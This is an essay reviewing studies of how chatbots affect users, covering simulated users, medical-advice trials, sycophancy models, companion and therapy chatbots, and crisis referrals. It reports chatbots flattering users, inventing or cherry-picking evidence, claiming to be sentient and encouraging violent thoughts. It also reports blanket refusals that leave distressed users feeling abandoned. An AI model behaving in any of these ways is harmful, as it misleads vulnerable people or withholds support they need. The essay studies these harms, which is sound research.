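A test of whether chatbots feed delusions needs a simulated user who reacts realistically to agreement. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 real conversations in which ChatGPT had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message.

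Real users pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. Luna pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time after both. The error in the effect of a challenge is

(27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points.

Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that a judge model considered false, Luna disputed the endorsement 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real users. It often argued against the belief of the person it was playing. A simulator like this could abandon a delusion that a real user would keep, which would hide the harm done by a flattering chatbot.

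Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, however, changed their reactions about as much as real users did, though they pushed back far too often overall. Luna was given only the earlier messages, and explicit instructions to hold a belief might help. The reactions were also labelled by AI models, and the 12-point error almost disappeared with one alternative judge model.

### Medical advice that people could not use

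*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested outcomes more directly. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to play the patient and randomly assigned each to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

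| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People without an assigned chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as those with one, and were more likely to name a relevant condition.

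In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of all conversations, but about half the time the person's answer didn't include it. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

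In 300 conversations with the same three models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition nearly twice as often as people did. They also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another, people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no detectable relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, so the study is better evidence that simulated patients do too well than that their results fail to show which scenarios are hard for people.

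Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were already old at publication. Newer chatbots may ask better questions, and newer simulators may be more realistic. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging how urgently a patient needs care. Five of them averaged 70.1 per cent with a natural format and 63.6 per cent with a constrained one. But the test used written messages with no human user, so the results can't show what people would leave out or ignore. Bean's experiment needs repeating with current models, and ideally with people who are ill, since its participants didn't have the symptoms they were asking about.

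*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested whether models can predict how a text changes its reader's opinion. 391 British participants gave their opinions before and after reading Reddit comments, and six models simulated each person. When the models knew a person's starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias in direction. But their simulated people changed their minds more often than real ones and by smaller amounts, and no model managed to rank the comments by how convincing they were. A harm score also has to rank replies by their effect on users, and a simulator that makes every change small will miss the rare user who changes a lot.

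### A user made of equations

The user in Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, is a mathematical model. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
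2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides the simulated user's odds on the falsehood by (3/5) / (2/5), or 1.5. She becomes 99 per cent sure of it once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130 and she needs odds of 99 to 1. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent. With a completely sycophantic one, it is about half, because the reports carry no information and only amplify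 whichever opinion gets ahead by chance.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence helps but doesn't solve the problem, because it can still choose which true evidence to mention. When the user states the false belief, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it 1 − (3/5)² = 64 per cent of the time, so a chatbot that selects evidence to agree with the user can report a supporting piece that often. An impartial chatbot would do so only 40 per cent of the time.

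Chandra and colleagues also model a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much. She spirals much less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. If her picture of the chatbot is correct, she must spiral rarely, because a general result about Bayesian updating limits her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the falsehood to 1 in 99, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thought possible. The user who spirals often is "ideal" only in the sense that she calculates correctly, since she is wrong about the chatbot.

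The model proves that, under its assumptions, flattery is enough to cause a spiral even in a user who is neither foolish nor irrational. It can't show how many people spiral or which ones, because the imagined user has no friends to ask, no other source of news and no history of psychosis, and she never gets bored and leaves.

Chandra and colleagues treat their simulated user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. I don't think this follows. A real person may have better information than the simulated user, and someone too stubborn to update their beliefs would never grow more confident of a false one. Researchers could still test a prediction of the model in a randomised trial, using harmless beliefs. A chatbot that only tells the truth, but picks its facts to please, should leave more people confident of something false than one that picks true facts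 at random.

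## Trials and records of people who use chatbots

Two Princeton researchers have run an experiment that comes close to testing this prediction about selected facts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people play a guessing game with GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers are even. They made a guess in each of three rounds and said how confident they were, and between rounds the chatbot showed them another set of numbers. The groups differed in the chatbot's instructions:

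| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show numbers that fit both the rule and the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Show numbers that fit the rule but not the guess | 14.1% |
| Show even numbers from a random list | 29.5% |
| Flatter the user | 11.8% |
| None beyond running the game | 5.9% |

The first chatbot made no false statements, yet its users found the rule less than a third as often as people who saw random numbers. More people in the random group left before the end, but even counting all of them as failures, about a quarter of the group found the rule. The theory predicts that numbers contradicting the guess would help a lot, but the difference between 14.1 and 8.4 per cent could be due to chance.

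Users of the flattering chatbot did no worse than users of ordinary GPT-5.1, which also left people overconfident. A rater scoring these conversations for flattery would still have given the flattering chatbot the worst score. The harm came from the choice of examples, and a rater who didn't know the rule would have had trouble seeing anything wrong with those examples.

### Weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or might do, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A judge model checked a sample of the conversations and confirmed that the versions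 behaved as intended, so the trial had in effect randomised the sycophancy score.

People who used the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one did, and felt better afterward. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional well-being was no different.

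This is some of the best evidence that a score for a chatbot's conduct can reflect something about its users' lives. Users rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful, even though its users reported lower satisfaction than the neutral chatbot's users. But this is one small effect on a measure that the researchers had registered as exploratory. The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, while the satisfaction question was in the weekly ones, so the trial can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

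Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for users who were especially affected. The effects on the study's main outcomes were no larger in people with few social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. A profile listing those traits would not have helped a rater predict whom the chatbot would affect.

Other experiments have also found that chatbots have immediate appeal but little lasting benefit. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic models made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the model. It also cites Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily took a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off for it. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), those people had talked to the chatbot for 20 minutes and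 reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

A month-long trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points in the moment, but the lift shrank with repeated use. After a month, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05). This rules out all but a tiny average effect over a month, although some people could still have been harmed while others benefited. Many raters would probably have scored the two kinds of chatbot very differently.

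### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Every week, participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use.

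By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Everyone had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and the time of year could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

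Judge models labelled each of the chatbot's messages for 18 kinds of considerate or improper behaviour. The table sets two of those labels beside the outcomes, which are adjusted for how long people used the chatbot:

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic messages | 47% | 29% | 43% |
| Messages that validate the user's feelings | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Loneliness (1 to 4), compared with text | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
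| Emotional dependence (1 to 5), compared with text | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5), compared with text | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The text version also ignored users' boundaries in 3 per cent of messages, compared with 14 per cent for the engaging voice. Ranking the three versions by these labels would have put text first, but its users did slightly worse on all three outcomes.

The gap in loneliness is small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and spoken conversations differ from typed ones in many ways that the labels don't cover. Adjusting for time is also problematic, because the voices themselves led people to talk for longer (about six minutes a day with the engaging voice and four with text). With heavy use, the neutral voice, which was the least supportive, was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. Both too much and too little warmth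 may be bad for people, which a rubric that only adds marks for warmth can't represent.

The results cover only the 981 people who completed the study, out of 2,539 who enrolled. The researchers dropped anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, so the results would leave out anyone who stopped using the chatbot because it upset them.

A companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describes 25 classifiers that detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot using a pet name. OpenAI ran them on more than 3 million ordinary conversations. Users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the classifiers more often, as did trial participants who had been lonely at the start.

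So the classifiers detect something real about users, but that makes it harder to use them to measure a chatbot's effects. If lonely people prompt more emotional replies from a chatbot, those replies will correlate with loneliness even when they do no harm. Phang and colleagues list as an open question whether any measure of individual conversations tracks the longer-term effect on users.

They also give an example of how confusing such data can be. People who socialised little at the start used ChatGPT slightly more, and people who used it more tended to socialise less by the end. Yet those who socialised little at the start tended to socialise more by the end. The likely reason is regression to the mean, since people who score unusually low on one survey tend to score closer to average on the next.

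### Therapy chatbots and the patients they leave out

Trials of therapy chatbots measure symptoms. The best known tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that experts had fine-tuned for treatment, in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial as finding significant reductions in symptoms compared with a waiting list. This is good evidence that having Therabot is better than having nothing, but it doesn't show much about which of its replies helped or whether a rater could have identified them.

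Published studies provide limited evidence that chatbots are safe. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review, found no study that reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot. However, many of the studies did not report on adverse events at all, and attributing an event to a chatbot requires a judgement about its cause. Even a trial that reports carefully and finds no events among 100 users is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

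The people most likely to come to harm are also missing from these trials. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, point out that the trials mostly involve people with mild to moderate symptoms and tend to exclude those with acute or high-risk conditions. Even a pilot with psychiatric inpatients left out those who were actively psychotic, according to *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*. There are good reasons for these safeguards, but a trial that included no one with psychosis can't support a harm score for a user who has it.

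Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year. The team includes staff of Slingshot AI. By ten weeks, depression had fallen by an average of 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. These results would be impressive in a trial, but the study had no comparison group, and people often sign up for help when they feel worst, so some might have improved anyway. The improvement was also uneven, with 57 per cent of participants on a path that the researchers call non-responding.

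Users with a stronger early alliance with the chatbot did better, as in therapy with people. This is one of the few findings in which something about the conversations predicted how users fared. But as in the research on human therapists, the stronger alliance may be a result of recovery rather than a cause.

Some of these products score users' messages for danger as they arrive. In the pilot in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8 per cent of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call, so by their criteria all the alerts were false alarms. The pilot can't show how many people in danger set off no alert.

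### Chat logs and case notes

Trials exclude people at high risk, whereas collections of chat logs may consist almost entirely of them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many came from a support group. Gemini 3 labelled the 391,562 messages in the logs for 28 behaviours. Its labels agreed with the researchers' labels (kappa 0.566) almost as well as the researchers agreed with each other (0.613).

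More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 per cent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while messaging. Such conversations would score low on nearly any rubric, so the logs include some low-scoring conversations with users who came to harm.

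Like the 18 chat histories in DelusionEval, they can't show how often such conversations end badly. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 heavy users develops delusions and that all of them have very sycophantic logs. If half of all heavy users have logs like that, the risk for someone with such a log is

(1/10,000) / (1/2) = 2 in 10,000.

If only 1 per cent of heavy users have such logs, the risk is 1 in 100. The 19 logs fit both figures equally well, and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Deciding between the figures would require logs from similar users who came to no harm.

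In the logs, messages about romantic interest tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. This order doesn't establish causation either, and Moore and colleagues accept that such messages could cause heavy use or result from it.

Psychiatric records have the advantage that clinicians wrote them for other purposes. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, searched psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Such a search can only find patients who mentioned the chatbot to a clinician, and only if the clinician wrote it down. Case notes are also unlikely to contain the conversation, so there are usually no replies to score.

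### Companion users a year later

Surveys reach a wider range of people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were heavily engaged at first tended to stay that way, and continued engagement was associated with lower well-being. The more engaged users spent less time with other people, which accounted for most of this association.

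The evidence that companionship "predicts" lower well-being, as the title says, is weak. Engagement at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, and the indirect links were tiny, at 0.02 or 0.03 on a standardised scale. Those indirect links rely on measurements of engagement, social contact and well-being from the same follow-up survey, so people who were already unhappy or seeing less of their friends may have turned to the chatbot for company. Nearly two-thirds of the original group are also missing from the follow-up survey.

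*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared changes in Reddit users who took up AI companions with changes in three other groups of users. Expressions of loneliness rose by 63 to 106 per cent more among the companion users than in the other groups. The comparison groups strengthen the study, but its measure of loneliness is the language of people's posts, and someone who joins a forum about AI companions may write more about loneliness without feeling any lonelier.

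### Crisis referrals

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. About half had thought about suicide in the past year. Most harm scores are about this group, but trials seldom include it.

Three-quarters of participants found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3 per cent found them harmful that often. People with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts reported more reliance, more destabilising experiences and more of what the researchers call harm-facilitating behaviour. In such behaviour, a chatbot normalises something harmful, discourages the user from talking to others or reinforces a groundless belief. Of the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, 19 had experienced at least one of these.

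This is consistent with the concern that a reply can be worse for some people than for others, but the survey can't rule out other explanations. People in crisis may bring up subjects that chatbots handle worse, or may be more likely to remember bad replies.

The results on crisis referrals are directly relevant to scoring because many current rubrics give credit for such referrals. Nearly nine in ten participants had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support, and few objected to it. Yet those who received it more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, interval 0.66 to 1.86). A suggestion to talk to a friend, relative or peer was associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49).

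Referrals may still help despite the first result. The interval includes a sizeable benefit, most participants were already in treatment, and chatbots probably give more referrals to people who are struggling and less able to act on them. The second result may partly reflect what users tell the chatbot, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has mentioned one. Varadarajan and colleagues found the contrast hard to dismiss because both questions used the same scale. A randomised trial of the two suggestions would be fairly easy to run.

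Participants also ranked six replies to someone who says that part of them wants to die. Overall, they preferred a reply that acknowledges the person and then gives crisis resources. Participants without suicidal thoughts strongly preferred resources or a human over further conversation. This preference was weaker among participants with suicidal thoughts and almost absent among those with two or more signs of risk.

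Some participants had concrete reasons not to act on a referral, though clinicians may reasonably answer that people in crisis aren't always the best judges of what they need. One participant feared that going into hospital would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care, and a phone number doesn't help with that.

### Harm from refusals

A refusal can also do harm. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), many users described the general advice at the end of a refusal as dismissive or out of reach, and one called suggestions such as a walk outside "ableist". The mental health professionals in the same study agreed that a referral can feel like abandonment, but they thought letting a chatbot handle a crisis was riskier.

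*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a stock helpline message may be less likely to try again. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this problem "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and suggests that it could even raise the risk of physical harm. Both papers argue for these effects without measuring them. The evidence that refusals cause harm comes from what users say about them, which is enough to take the harm seriously but not to estimate its size.

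The size matters a great deal for how to read a harm score. Suppose that two chatbots each have 1,000 conversations with people in distress. Chatbot A gives 20 harmful replies and never refuses. Chatbot B gives 5 harmful replies and refuses 200 times. If a harmful reply adds 5 points of distress and a refusal adds 1, then

total harm from A = 20 × 5 = 100 points

total harm from B = 5 × 5 + 200 × 1 = 225 points.

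A score that counts only harmful content makes B look four times as safe, although B does more than twice the damage. B is the safer chatbot if a refusal adds less than 0.375 points, but no study has measured how much a refusal adds.

Judge models may add to the problem. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that when its judge model disagrees with clinicians, the judge is usually stricter. If it also gives low scores to good replies that stay engaged with the user, a chatbot trained on those scores could disengage too often.

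### No study linking scores to later outcomes

No published study appears to have scored chatbot replies for harm and then checked whether the scores predicted what happened to the people who received them. Varadarajan and colleagues say that clinically grounded tests of general-purpose chatbots are multiplying, but that nobody has shown that any of these tests predicts how real high-risk users will fare. A review by Alexander Diel and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, found it unclear how sycophancy and other faults affect users.

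Designers usually validate their scores against human judgments of risk, not against what happened to users. The VERA-MH study says that a mental health safety benchmark is valid only if its output aligns with expert clinicians. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 for its judge model at separating conversations that the researchers had selected as high-risk from those they had selected as low-risk. This shows that the model's scores closely match the researchers' own idea of risk.

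The closest thing to a direct test is *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), in which 766 people shared their ChatGPT histories and completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depression symptoms in the past two weeks. GPT-4o-mini labelled the conversations for features including how sycophantic the replies were and whether they pointed the user to professional help.

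The labels hardly differed between people with at least moderate symptoms of depression and people without. Total sycophancy was 3.86 in the first group and 3.83 in the second. ChatGPT suggested professional help in 16.9 per cent of the relevant exchanges with the first group and 16.0 per cent with the second, although the more depressed users disclosed more and asked for support more often. Uncritical agreement was slightly higher with the depressed users, but the difference was not reliable after the researchers adjusted for the topic, the model and other differences.

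A harm score based on these labels would therefore have been almost no help in identifying who was depressed. This isn't quite a failed validation, because nobody had validated GPT-4o-mini's labels and Sehgal and colleagues measured depression only once. They can't say whether anyone got better or worse after a given kind of reply.

Each of these studies has some of what a direct test would need:

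| Study | Comparison | What happened to users | Who scored the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Other versions of ChatGPT | Four scales, weekly for four weeks | Judge models |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Other versions, and no chatbot for some outcomes | Social satisfaction and other scales over three weeks | A judge model, on a sample |
| Hull and colleagues | None | Symptoms for up to a year | No harm score |
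| Zhang and colleagues | Less engaged users | Well-being, twice | Nobody |
| Moore and colleagues | None | Users' or families' accounts of harm | A judge model |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | Users without suicidal thoughts | Recalled reactions, once | Users, from memory |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Users with fewer symptoms | Depression, once | A judge model |

The MIT and OpenAI trial comes closest to having all the data needed, because it has labelled messages and repeated outcomes for the same 981 people. About 780 people are enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between a score and a later change in loneliness. Fang and colleagues compared the labels across the three versions of the chatbot, which gives only three data points. Comparing individual users would be more informative, but it would not separate the effect of the replies from the effect of being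 the kind of person who elicits them. To do that, researchers would have to randomise the replies, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for sycophancy.
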